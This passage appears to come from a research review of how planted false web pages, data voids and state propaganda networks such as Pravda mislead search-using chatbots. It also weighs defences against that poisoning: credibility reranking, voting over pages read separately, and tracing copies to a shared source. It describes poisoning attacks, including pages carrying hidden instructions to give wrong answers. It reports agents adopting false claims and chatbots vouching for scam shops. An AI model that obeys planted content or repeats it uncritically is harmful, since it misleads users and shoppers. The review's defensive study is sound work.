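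Models can often identify a false page when asked about it directly, but the page can still influence their answers. Zhu and colleagues kept a planted document only if five models with search access had all classed it as misleading. Three of those models then served as research agents and adopted the false conclusions in 50% to 76% of their reports under the main test conditions. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) reports a similar result for product rankings. When asked, all but one of the models tested identified a planted search snippet as fake in 98% to 100% of trials, but such snippets could still influence the models' rankings.

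A direct question gives the model one document to check and a reason to doubt it, whereas in a research task the document arrives among many others while the model is trying to finish an answer. Timing also matters. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the documents appeared before the research began, and in 85.5% when they appeared just before the agent wrote the report. Later research seems to correct some early mistakes, but an agent about to write its report does no more research.

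*SAFESEARCH* offers some evidence that considering the credibility of sources helps. The planted page succeeded in 15% of runs when summaries of GPT-5-mini's reasoning discussed credibility, and in 35% when they didn't. Some pages may have been easier to doubt, so this doesn't prove that the discussion protected the model.

### Do stronger models resist better?

Stronger models generally do better within one company's range, but the differences between companies are often larger. In the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini families that Chen and colleagues tested, larger models always endorsed false claims less often than smaller ones. Yet GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, endorsed false claims in 0.8% of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 21.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also failed in 18 cases that Gemini 3 Flash got right.

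In other tests, general ability is an even poorer guide to how well a model resists false pages. In *SAFESEARCH*, GPT-5 did no better than GPT-5-mini when both ran their own searches, and asking for more reasoning did not clearly help. Of the three models that Zhu and colleagues tested, the most capable by a standard index adopted the false claim most often in one of the two agent systems. How developers train a model to treat sources probably matters more than its size.

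For GPT-5, the value of *s* depends heavily on the test. *Synthetic Web* puts it at about 0.18, and if one question in 20 turned up a planted article, accuracy would fall by about 2.3 percentage points. The misinformation cases in *SAFESEARCH* put *s* at no more than 0.64. Across all five types of harm in that test, the planted page failed to mislead GPT-5 in 95% of cases when the model ran its own searches. *Synthetic Web* required the model to extract an exact fact about an invented world, while in *SAFESEARCH* it could often succeed by rejecting a claim or saying the evidence was weak.

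### How realistic are the tests?

All three main studies start with the false page already in the search results. Getting it there may be the hardest part on the open web, where it has to compete with established sites. If planted sources reached 2% of relevant searches and misled Gemini 3 Flash at its average rate of 31.4%, they would produce a false endorsement in about 0.6% of answers. The next section looks at real campaigns, whose pages may not reach the search results.

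Invented subjects also make the tests harder than many everyday questions. A model that lacks information about a law can't detect an error in the stated penalty, and no real page will contradict a claim about a product that doesn't exist. Some misinformation questions in *SAFESEARCH* concern apparently invented medicines, such as a migraine drug called Neurozap. These resemble data voids, which are subjects with few reliable pages. Real data voids are fairly common for new drugs, small companies and breaking news, but the results provide little evidence about how models handle a false claim that hundreds of good pages contradict.

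*Synthetic Web* removed questions that GPT-5 could answer from memory, so it can't show whether a false page makes a model abandon a correct answer it could have given from memory. The first section's *c* is close to zero here, so searching can hardly produce worse results than not searching.

Other features made the tests easier for models than a real attack would be. *SAFESEARCH* used one page per question, did not tailor it to any model and did not ask for persuasive writing. When the researchers did ask for it, the pages misled models more often. Some features may instead have made models easier to mislead. The agents were mostly simple research versions, which may lack protections that companies build into their products. Zhu and colleagues tested a commercial product, Gemini Deep Research, but had to supply the false documents as local files, which a system may reasonably trust more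 than a page from the web.

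## Has deliberate pollution of the web changed what chatbots say?

A false page on the open web competes with every other page on its subject. In a data void, few of those pages are reliable. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd described this problem in 2019 for search engines, which tend to return whatever pages they have, even when no reliable site has covered the topic.

Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, contrasts two examples from tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, where Sadeghi is an editor. The first was the massacre in Bucha, a Ukrainian town, which news outlets had covered heavily in many languages. All the leading chatbots tested except China's DeepSeek correctly described a Russian atrocity. The second was a story circulated by Russian state media that Jepp Hansen, a Danish F-16 pilot, had died in a Russian strike in January 2025. Several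 chatbots reported his death as fact, but no such pilot existed. The Danish military told NewsGuard that several of its employees share the name but have no connection to the story.

A search for an invented pilot mostly returns pages that repeat the invention. As with the invented products in the previous section, the model has no information that could contradict these pages. Reporters have little reason to write about the pilot until the rumour has spread.

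The first section's formula shows that a campaign of a given size reduces accuracy more when there are fewer true pages about the subject. Suppose a campaign publishes five false pages, and the model is equally likely to rely on any page about the subject. The share of apparently decisive pages that are true, *t*, is 0.95 with 95 true pages, 0.5 with five, and zero with none. If the model answers correctly 90% of the time after a true page and 10% after a false one, its accuracy in these three cases is 86%, 50% and 10%.

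The controlled tests in the previous section put the false page into the search results. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) left real search systems to find such pages. They devised 56 data voids, published one page for each on the live web, and 25 days later asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The pages appeared in 31% of the 504 answers, usually as a citation. The host site mattered most, and pages on the least visible sites never appeared. Claims tied to breaking news appeared most often. A sceptical tone in the question made little difference to whether the page appeared, but it produced more warnings.

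A page can appear in an answer without misleading the reader, and 40 of the 149 answers that cited a page or repeated its content expressed some doubt about it. The other 109, or 22% of all the answers, expressed none. The questions used the pages' own unusual terms and premises, as if the user had already heard a rumour, so the result doesn't show how often people run into data voids on their own.

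People fill these gaps for different reasons. A government may want readers to believe a story, while a business wants chatbots to recommend its product over rivals. A fraudster needs only a few visitors to pay, so a link to the fraudster's site without a warning can be enough, whatever else the answer contains. Most of the research is about governments, particularly Russia's.

### The Pravda network

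Chatbots were repeating Russian falsehoods before researchers began reporting a campaign to influence AI. *Stochastic lies* (Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues, 2024) tested three chatbots in October 2023 with 28 prompts about the war in Ukraine, each repeated four times. Depending on the chatbot, 27% to 44% of answers departed at least partly from what three experts considered accurate. Some of these answers were about the number of Russian soldiers killed, on which estimates differ widely. Outlets directly tied to the Kremlin made up less than 1% of Perplexity's references, so few of its errors can have come straight from them.

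The Pravda network is a Moscow-based group of about 150 news sites that published some 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, it republishes material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing its own. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, concluded in February 2025 that the network was probably trying to influence AI systems more than human readers. This tactic is called LLM grooming.

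Grooming could work by getting planted pages into a model's training data or into the search results it uses to answer a question. Only the second is a retrieval problem, but auditors who see just the final answers can't always tell which one happened.

Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported NewsGuard's first test of the network's effect, in which ten leading chatbots repeated its false claims in about a third of their answers. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* gives the exact figure as 33.5%, with 48.2% of answers debunking the claim and the rest inconclusive. Sadeghi and Blachez describe the 3.6 million articles as now part of chatbots' output, but the number published doesn't show how many any model has processed. They also quote John Mark Dougan, an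 American fugitive turned propagandist, who told Russian officials in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The remark is evidence of his intentions, but it doesn't show that the plan worked.

By the time of NewsGuard's May audit, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated Russian falsehoods, citing other propaganda outlets instead. Sadeghi concludes that blocking sites does little once a story has spread across the web. The result also suggests that the Pravda pages may have had little additional effect, since the same stories were available elsewhere.

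NewsGuard's August 2025 audit covered false claims about politics, health, international affairs and companies. The share of answers containing false information rose from 18% to 35% in a year, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). Chatbots also gained web search over that year. The Decoder reports that their refusal rate fell from 31% to zero and that debunking became more common. If every answer was a debunk, a refusal or a repetition of the false claim, debunks rose from 51% to 65%. Among answers that were not refusals, the false share rose from 26% to 35%, so roughly half of the overall increase may come from chatbots answering questions they used to decline.

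### Leading questions about obscure claims

NewsGuard's headline rates don't describe ordinary use, because the August audit combined neutral questions with leading ones that assumed the claim was true and malicious ones that tried to get around the chatbot's safeguards. The averages also depend on which chatbots NewsGuard tested. Inflection's gave false information in 57% of its answers, Perplexity in 47% and Gemini in 17%. NewsGuard has an interest in the findings, because it sells a data service meant to protect AI systems from false claims.

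Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) objected in *LLMs grooming or data voids* that the March report on Pravda lacked a full list of questions and scoring rules, and that it relied on obscure questions designed to evade safety filters. They also said the report counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated the claim. The published breakdown seems to weaken this objection, because it lists debunks separately.

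In April 2025, researchers tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok with 13 prompts. Five came from NewsGuard, five closely matched very specific Pravda stories, and three concerned claims that reputable outlets had widely debunked. The researchers ran the prompts repeatedly in Britain and Switzerland and collected 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported the false claim.

Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers, almost all from Copilot and almost all in response to the narrow prompts. About 20 of these answers included a warning, while around ten presented the Pravda version as one side of a dispute. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of prompts, so the pattern suggests data voids. But the comparison relies on only three broad prompts, and a flood of false pages might succeed only where few other pages compete with them. It is more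 telling that 17 of the 21 false answers cited no Pravda page.

Pravda material can also reach chatbots through more respectable sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had regularly cited the network's pages. Wikipedia was Perplexity's most-cited source in the 2023 test, so counting only citations to Pravda sites would miss some of the network's influence.

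The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), an American think tank, later counted citations to a much wider group of outlets. FDD (2026) chose citations because there is no universal standard for judging whether an answer is biased. It counted "state-aligned" media, meaning outlets that follow a government's agenda and lack editorial independence. Chatbots cited these outlets in 57% of answers about international conflicts, according to AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026). This figure doesn't measure how many answers were false, because a chatbot may cite a state broadcaster to report that government's position or to reject it, and an answer counts even if it has only one such link among several independent ones.

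### The NPR and NewsGuard experiment

Unlike these audits, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published in August 2026, examines whether a person would have done better with an ordinary search. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each, the researchers wrote one neutral question, such as "did this happen?", and one leading question, such as "why did this happen?"

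In mid-July, NewsGuard asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude the 30 questions, all with internet access. NPR collected the first page of results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Russia's Yandex. It also collected the AI summaries above the results on the first three; Yandex rarely produced one.

NPR judged each AI answer on three criteria: whether it opened with an accurate reply or challenged the false premise, whether it accurately analysed the claim or its sources at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. NPR counted an answer that met all three as a debunk, one that met none as a complete failure, and anything in between as muddled.

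On average, the chatbots debunked the claims about three quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six chatbots and Google's AI Overview rejected the premise. Meta AI did worse on a claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment there. It attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. A pro-Russian network had spread a video imitating the magazine. Meta AI said only in the sixth paragraph and again at the end that it had found no official confirmation, so NPR did not count the answer as a debunk.

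To compare chatbots with ordinary search, NPR counted a response as a failure only if it did not challenge the falsehood at all. A results page failed if its only relevant links uncritically repeated the claim. By this measure, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines, and the AI summaries failed more often than both. The summaries still debunked most of the claims overall, but their performance varied widely. Google's debunked the claims most of the time, Bing's failed to most of the time, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed summaries for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on fewer than 15 answers.

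The rule was lenient on search engines because a results page passed if one relevant link did not repeat the falsehood, even if a hurried reader would never have clicked on it. But including Yandex, which most people in the United States or Europe don't use, may have raised the average failure rate for search engines.

Google objected that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and that the questions were rare and did not represent normal use. DuckDuckGo made similar criticisms. The objection about context is somewhat valid for muddled answers, but less so for the comparison with search results, which used only complete failures. Google is probably right that few people ask such questions, so the experiment measures what happens when someone looks into a propaganda claim, but not how often people do. NewsGuard also already knew about all 15 narratives, and the results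 might have been different for newer or more obscure ones.

The table shows why the rates from these tests don't form a trend.

| Test | Prompts | What counted against the chatbot | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makhortykh and colleagues, October 2023 | 28 on the war in Ukraine | Any departure from the experts' answer | 27% to 44% |
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims from Pravda sites | Repeating the claim | 33.5% |
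| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 on Russian claims | Supporting the claim | 5% |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | False claims in the news | Repeating the claim | 35% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 30 on state-backed claims | Anything short of a full debunk | About 25% |

The rate for March 2025 is nearly seven times the rate for April, although both tests concerned the Pravda network and shared some prompts. Differences in questions, chatbots and scoring rules probably explain most of that gap. NPR and NewsGuard used no malicious prompts in July 2026, which should make the chatbots look better than in the August 2025 audit, but NPR's stricter scoring should make them look worse. The tests are too different to show how much chatbots have improved.

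### Fake shops and a hot-dog champion

A business or a fraudster can work on a smaller scale than a government. Futurism's *ChatGPT caught recommending scam products* recounts that earlier in 2026 a BBC journalist published a blog post designed to influence chatbots, and ChatGPT then told other users that he was a renowned hot-dog-eating champion. He had made up the claim to show how easy the trick was. Nobody else had any reason to write about him as a competitive eater, so the topic was a data void.

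A company could use the journalist's method to promote itself. In an experiment by the marketing agency Fractl, models recommended a fictional company in up to 100% of runs, according to ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026). Like the planted pages in the previous section, the experiment shows that models can be misled, but it doesn't measure how many real companies exploit this.

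When the British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley stopped being an independent company, scammers built convincing copies of its website. Shoppers still knew the brand, but the company no longer ran a shop that could compete with the copies. The scam-detection service Ask Silver found cloned stores in ChatGPT's shopping results, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT caught recommending scam products*.

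Podqi, a company that sells brand protection, tested how often chatbots recommend risky sites to shoppers. In September 2026, it asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from 151 brands, including Lululemon, Birkenstock and Le Creuset, and whether the brands had regional websites. Antipov (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. The overall rate across 6,795 answers was about 9%.

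Those rates include answers that warned the shopper. Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment, and 9% warned against it. About 5% of all answers therefore recommended a risky site. ChatGPT warned most often, in 24% of its answers that included a risky site. Perplexity called an unrelated site the official store of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were genuine.

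Podqi defines risky sites broadly, including shops that impersonate a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits and abandoned web addresses. An abandoned address does no immediate harm, but a scammer can later buy it and receive visitors from old chatbot answers. The study used prepared questions and did not measure how many real shoppers followed a bad link or lost money.

Risky links appeared about half as often for well-known brands as for small ones, as one would expect if data voids were the problem. Questions about regional sites and international delivery produced risky links 16% of the time. But chatbots sometimes named regional shops for brands that had never had any, possibly because the model guessed. The share of answers with risky sites fell from 12% to 7% between Podqi's two rounds of testing. Podqi's findings don't show whether the scammers were targeting AI. Fake shops have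 long tried to attract people through ordinary search engines, and a chatbot that uses search may find the same pages.

### Deliberate targeting or too few good pages?

Dougan's remark and the American Sunlight Project's analysis suggest that some Russian propagandists are trying to influence AI, but they may not be having much effect on its answers. To show an effect, researchers would need evidence that the answers would have been different without the campaign.

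The shortage of reliable pages explains more of the evidence so far than deliberate pollution does. It accounts for the contrast between Bucha and the invented pilot, and the difference between large and small brands. It also fits the findings of *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, for which the fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading models 22 questions about the UK every day for ten weeks. None of the models repeated the main false claims about sensitive civic subjects such as voter ID and asylum support, on which there is plenty of official information. They more often gave outdated figures or applied one UK nation's rules to all four.

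Full Fact's August 2026 analysis, by contrast, examined newly circulating falsehoods, including AI-generated images and stories about wars and royal quarrels. Several models repeated them before Full Fact had published its checks, when there was probably little reliable material online. Some errors persisted afterwards, so a shortage of good pages can't be the whole explanation. Such falsehoods can mislead a chatbot even if their creators were targeting only people on social media.

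Results also vary by language. Pravda translates its material on a large scale, and Sadeghi describes tests in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian, which have fewer reliable pages than English. Search may also work less well in those languages, as it seems to in Hindi. In its own tests, NewsGuard also found worse results in Russian, Chinese and Spanish. These languages have plenty of pages, but NewsGuard points to weaker fact-checking, less press freedom and more state-affiliated news.

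Publishers may also create data voids by accident. FDD's *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026) argues that when news outlets block AI crawlers, state-aligned media fill the gap. A chatbot can then lack good sources on a subject that a person with a browser would find well covered. The effect may be small for major events, because chatbots can usually find the same story at another outlet. NPR also found that AI answers and ordinary search results linked to state-controlled and state-aligned sites at similar rates, which would be surprising if blocking pushed only chatbots toward those sites.

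Governments can also influence models without targeting them. Waight (2026) reports that models are more favourable to governments when used in the languages of countries with less media freedom, and that training data includes text scripted by the Chinese state. The state wrote this text for its own public. Better search might dilute the text's influence on an answer, but would not remove that influence from the model.

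A working paper by Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, examines the two explanations together. According to NPR, it finds that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. This suggests that the mix of sources matters, but the finding doesn't show whether campaigns that add questionable sources matter more than neglect that reduces the number of reliable ones, because both change the mix.

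Varying the number of false pages and the number of reliable pages separately would be a better test of whether flooding or scarcity explains the errors. More audits of obscure claims won't settle this, since both explanations predict errors there. If flooding the web works, adding false pages should produce more errors even when the number of reliable pages stays the same. If scarcity is the main problem, one reliable page should help about as much against a hundred copies of a false claim as against a single copy. Guerra and colleagues have already shown that, even without a flood, one false page can be enough when no other pages cover the topic. In the experiments with poisoned document stores, adding true texts sharply reduced the success of most attacks.

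Fact-checkers could run a version of this test on the real web. Full Fact's before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of its article from the effects of other news coverage or an update to the model. If it published its checks for a random half of the claims first and held back the rest for a few days, any extra improvement in chatbots' answers about the first half would come from the new pages. The delay would leave the other claims unanswered for longer, so harmless claims would be the best candidates.

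Search companies could test the Pravda network's influence more directly by removing its sites from the index and rerunning the same questions. If the answers stayed the same, either other sites were carrying the stories or the model had learned them in training. Running the questions with search turned off would help separate those possibilities, as would the companies' records of which pages each model received. NPR found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones, but the citations alone can't show whether those sources caused the failures or whether reliable pages were missing.

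## Can better reasoning or filtering make up for bad sources?

Search engines will always return some false or outdated pages. A chatbot can still answer correctly if the model recognises them, or if other software removes them before the model reads them. In the first section's notation, better judgement by the model raises *s*, the chance of a right answer despite a false page. Filtering raises *t*, the share of apparently decisive pages that are true. It can also lower *r*, because filters usually remove some true pages along with the false ones.

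### What four chat assistants cited

*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, published in October 2025, measured how assistants chose sources when users asked about misinformation. The researchers took 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, 20 each on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues. They wrote six prompts for each claim, three from a user checking it and three from a user who already believed it. They ran all 600 prompts on each assistant through its company's ordinary website, with search switched on.

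They rated the cited sites mainly with Media Bias/Fact Check, which covers about 8,000 sites, and excluded unrated sites from the credibility figures. A language model then split the answers into factual statements and compared each one with the cited pages.

| Assistant | Sources per conversation | Credible sources | Non-credible sources | Statements with support | Statements with credible support |
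|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 75.2% | 2.3% | 82.8% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| Perplexity | 6 | 86.3% | 0.7% | 86.0% | 81.1% |
| Qwen Chat | 8 | 80.0% | 1.1% | 74.1% | 71.6% |

Perplexity cited the fewest sources, and its sources were the most credible. Non-credible sources were rare overall, but they made up 4.6% of GPT-4o's sources on the war in Ukraine. On that topic, the four assistants together cited about 130 disinformation sources, roughly three quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets. GPT-4o cited a slightly higher share of non-credible sources for users who believed a claim (2.7%) than for users who were checking it (1.8%), but the difference could be due to chance.

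The conditions were fairly easy because fact-checkers had already written about every claim, and their sites supplied 16% to 35% of the citations. The study didn't check whether the answers were true.

GPT-5 has a thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. This mode switched on automatically in 58 of the 600 conversations. In those, 85.8% of the rated sources were credible and 0.4% were non-credible, compared with 69.8% and 2.2% in the rest. Credibility was higher with thinking in all five topics, so the mix of topics can't explain the gap. But thinking mode may have switched on more often for claims that had better sources. Even if thinking caused the improvement, it did so by leading the model to find or cite better pages. That is a change in retrieval, and it doesn't show that reasoning helps a model cope with bad pages it has already received.

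### More reasoning about the same pages

A test of whether better reasoning can make up for bad sources would keep the search results fixed and vary only the reasoning. Walters and colleagues came close when they gave gemma-4-31b the same ten saved results with reasoning on and off. Its accuracy changed by less than three points, perhaps because the model often had only snippets to reason about. This comparison covered only one model, which is too few to settle the question.

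In most other tests, a model that reasons more also searches more. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) ran gpt-oss-20b on versions of BrowseComp-Plus where the documents could be in a different language from the question. Higher reasoning effort improved both accuracy and recall, but it also raised searches per question from about two to more than 26. When the languages differed, high effort only reached about the same accuracy as low effort on the original documents. Higher effort made up for some of the damage from poor retrieval, largely because the model searched more.

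### Ranking by credibility

Software can also take credibility into account before the model reads anything. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a simple rule:

score = similarity to the question × weight for the type of source

The weights included 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user posts, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-written text. A blog post with a similarity of 0.8 scores 0.40, and a government page with a similarity of 0.5 scores 0.45, so the government page ranks higher.

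On ten queries over 120 health documents, the rule raised the share of relevant documents in the top five from 48% to 72%. But the share taken up by ten false documents that the researchers had planted fell only from 32% to 28%, and it rose on two queries. A false page with a low weight can still outrank reliable pages if it matches the question much more closely. For example, a user post with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.36, which outranks any research paper with a similarity below about 0.38. False documents labeled as coming from a better source were even harder to push down. The test was very small and measured only the ranking, not the answers.

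The researchers chose these weights by hand. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) instead updates each source's score from users' feedback on whether the answers were correct, so the scores are only as reliable as the users' judgment.

Some systems show the model a reliability label and let it decide how to use it. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) argue that labels should affect a model's confidence and its decision to look for more evidence, but that the evidence should decide the verdict. When they swapped the labels HIGH and LOW and kept the evidence the same, 4% to 23% of confident verdicts from Qwen3 models changed, as did 16% to 50% of those from a model that other researchers had trained for fact-checking.

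Most of the changes were to or from "not enough information", which a cautious developer might want when trust is low. But in the main test, 13% to 40% were reversals between "supports" and "refutes", so an incorrect label can produce an incorrect answer. Stating the rule in the prompt made verdicts change more often in 14 of 15 comparisons, mostly because the same prompt advised against committing to an answer based on low-trust evidence. Training a four-billion-parameter model on each claim with both sets of labels reduced the changes in four of six settings, but the same training had no detectable effect on an eight-billion-parameter model.

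One score for a whole document also can't separate a false sentence from the true ones around it. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) breaks documents into single facts, has a language model rate the credibility of each, and builds the answer from facts that are both relevant and credible. This lets it use a true fact from an unreliable site. The method beat earlier ones on three sets of multi-step questions with planted falsehoods. However, the ratings depend on what the model can recognise as false, so the method probably helps least with new or obscure facts.

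### Approved and excluded sites

Lists turn credibility into a yes-or-no decision. An excluded list blocks known bad sites, and an approved list admits only the sites on it. Developers can start from public lists such as the Iffy Index of Unreliable Sources, which is cited in the site-credibility dataset *CRED-1* (2026).

Blocking a list of sites removes few good pages, but it misses new sites and copies of blocked pages on unlisted sites, as NewsGuard found with the Pravda network. Allowing only approved sites avoids this problem but excludes many more good pages. GPT-5 cited 2,425 different sites in the October 2025 study, which covered only 100 claims.

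An approved list of sources can make pages more reliable, but finding fewer decisive pages can quickly cancel that benefit. In the first section's example with false pages, the system found an apparently decisive page for 60% of questions, 80% of those pages were true, and its accuracy was 52.4%. If an approved list raised the share of true pages to 95%, accuracy would improve only if the system still found an apparently decisive page for at least 49% of questions. If it found one for only 45%, accuracy would fall to 49.7%. An approved list therefore suits a narrow subject with a few authoritative sites, such as drug labels, better than general questions.

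### Reading pages separately and voting

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence that doesn't require knowing which sites are reliable. The model reads each page separately and outputs either an answer to the question or a statement that the page doesn't help. Software then combines the answers. A false page can corrupt only the answer based on it, whereas in an ordinary prompt it can affect how the model interprets everything else.

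With a multiple-choice question and ten pages, a majority vote works like this:

| The ten pages | Votes for the true answer | Votes for the false answer | No answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight true, two false | 8 | 2 | 0 | True |
| Two false, eight on other subjects | 0 | 2 | 8 | False |
| Two true, eight copies of one false original | 2 | 8 | 0 | False |

In the first case, the two false pages can't change the result, whatever they contain. In general, an attacker who adds *k* pages can give the runner-up at most *k* more votes, so the winner is safe if it leads by more than *k* among the untouched pages. Disagreement among the untouched pages weakens this protection. If the eight untouched pages split four to three, with one giving no answer, two planted pages can turn a 4–3 win into a 4–5 loss.

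Answers in free text are harder to count, since "Mount Everest" and "The highest mountain is named Everest" mean the same thing. One of the team's methods counts each keyword at most once per answer, then asks the model to reply using only the frequent keywords. With one bad page among ten, the small model Mistral 7B was guaranteed to answer 71% of multiple-choice news questions and 38% of questions without options correctly, whatever the bad page contained. When the researchers planted a false page, accuracy on the open questions was 72% with the keyword method and 16% without it. With five bad pages out of ten, there was no longer any guarantee of accuracy.

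The two combining methods took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary reading. Long answers also got worse, and the keyword method lowered Mistral's score for short biographies from 78.4 to 64.8 out of 100. The methods are also weak on questions whose clues are spread over several pages, like those in BrowseComp-Plus, because no single page supports an answer.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps more of the text. It also starts with a separate answer from each page, but then tests every pair of answers for contradiction and finds the largest group of pages whose answers don't contradict one another. If two groups are equally large, it takes the one with the higher-ranked pages. The model then reads the whole group together. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on news questions with ten pages, one of which might contain hidden instructions to give a wrong answer.

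| Method | No attack | Bad page ranked first | Bad page ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| Keyword counting | 71% | 68% | 70% |
| Largest consistent group | 76% | 70% | 76% |

Shen and colleagues report a similar pattern for pages with false statements. They also prove that the chance of keeping a bad page approaches zero as the number of pages grows, if at most a fifth are bad and the contradiction test is accurate enough. With *PRA-RAG* (2026), another such method, a small model reached 68% accuracy when a fifth of its retrieved texts were poisoned, and gave the attacker's answer 1% of the time.

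The two teams disagree about whether to trust the ranking. Shen and colleagues treat a high rank as a sign of reliability, because search companies have spent decades fighting attempts to manipulate it. Xiang and colleagues ignore rank because attackers can influence it. The first view is more plausible for a web search engine that considers a site's reputation than for a retriever that ranks by similarity alone.

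Running several agents and counting their answers is a weaker safeguard than it seems. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that agents that share a model family or documents may provide much less independent information than one would expect from the number of answers.

### Tracing copies to one origin

In the third row of the voting table, the true answer would win by two votes to one if the system counted the eight copies as one source. In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) tested whether models do this. They created 100 sets of five pages about invented subjects. The pages in each set all repeat a claim that goes back to one weak source. In one set, every page says that a place called Veramoor was founded in 1204, and the citations lead to an anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing.

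Of twelve models that read the same pages, seven, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, presented 29% to 96% of the claims as established. The other five, GPT-5.5, o3 and three Claude models, did so for 0% to 5%. Good judgement can therefore make up for bad sources when the pages contain signs of the problem. These five models also accepted 79% to 100% of similar claims backed by independent records, so most of them weren't just rejecting everything. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most cautious and held back on about a fifth of the well-sourced claims.

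The task became harder when Jiao and colleagues wrote every page in the same neutral style and changed only which pages cited which. Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus then clearly distinguished claims with one shared origin from claims with two independent origins. The other two Claude models accepted most of the claims with a shared origin, so their earlier caution must have come from how the weak source described itself.

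A model could identify a claim's weak origin and still not use that information. When asked directly, GPT-4o classified 97 of the 100 weak claims correctly. But when the next step received only GPT-4o's summary, 76 of the 100 answers called the claim established. Attaching GPT-4o's verdict to the summary reduced that to three. When four cheaper OpenAI models received a correct verdict with each summary, they accepted all of the well-sourced claims and none of the weak ones. A person or system still has to reach the correct verdict, though, and web pages often copy claims without citing a source.

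Paraphrased copies with no visible link to their source are much harder to handle. Yang and colleagues compared several defences against eight such copies of a false claim in a Wikipedia collection. Without the copies, the small model Qwen2.5-7B answered some questions correctly. The first column below shows how many of those questions it answered with the false claim when the copies were present.

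| Defence | Correct answers replaced by the false claim | Accuracy with eight copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 5.5% |
| Prompt to be sceptical | 61.0% | 4.7% |
| Removing near-duplicates | 63.0% | 4.8% |
| Merging pages with a shared writing pattern | 59.4% | 5.8% |
| Debate between models that read different documents | 48.4% | 2.8% |
| Removing clusters of similar passages | 22.8% | 9.4% |
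| Training | 28.9% | 16.7% |
| Training and removing clusters | 12.8% | 19.0% |

The questions were hard, and the agents in the team's initial tests answered only 17% to 26% correctly even without false copies. Removing near-duplicates failed because the paraphrases differed too much. Removing clusters worked better against eight copies than against three, probably because a larger group is easier to detect, but such a filter might also discard several true pages that agree. The debate method gave no answer to 76% of questions even with no false copies in the collection.

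### Searching again and learning to check

Filtering can't recover a true page that duplicate pages have pushed out of the results. The agent has to search again, but often nothing prompts it to. *DRNOISE* (2026) found that research agents don't consistently check the underlying records when a page offers an attractive direct answer.

Forcing models to keep searching helps only somewhat. When Yang and colleagues made Search-R1 search at least three times, eight copies still replaced 55.5% of its correct answers, down from 69.1%. Required searches helped more in *SAFESEARCH*, where the planted page appeared only in the first search, whereas copies spread through a collection can appear in every search.

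Yang and colleagues therefore trained the model to search past the copies. In the first stage, it imitated records of successful searches by a larger model, which had received hints about where the original passage was. In the second, it practised on altered collections and received these rewards:

- 1 point for a correct answer after finding the original passage, or for declining when the researchers had deleted that passage
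- 0.25 points for a correct answer without finding the passage
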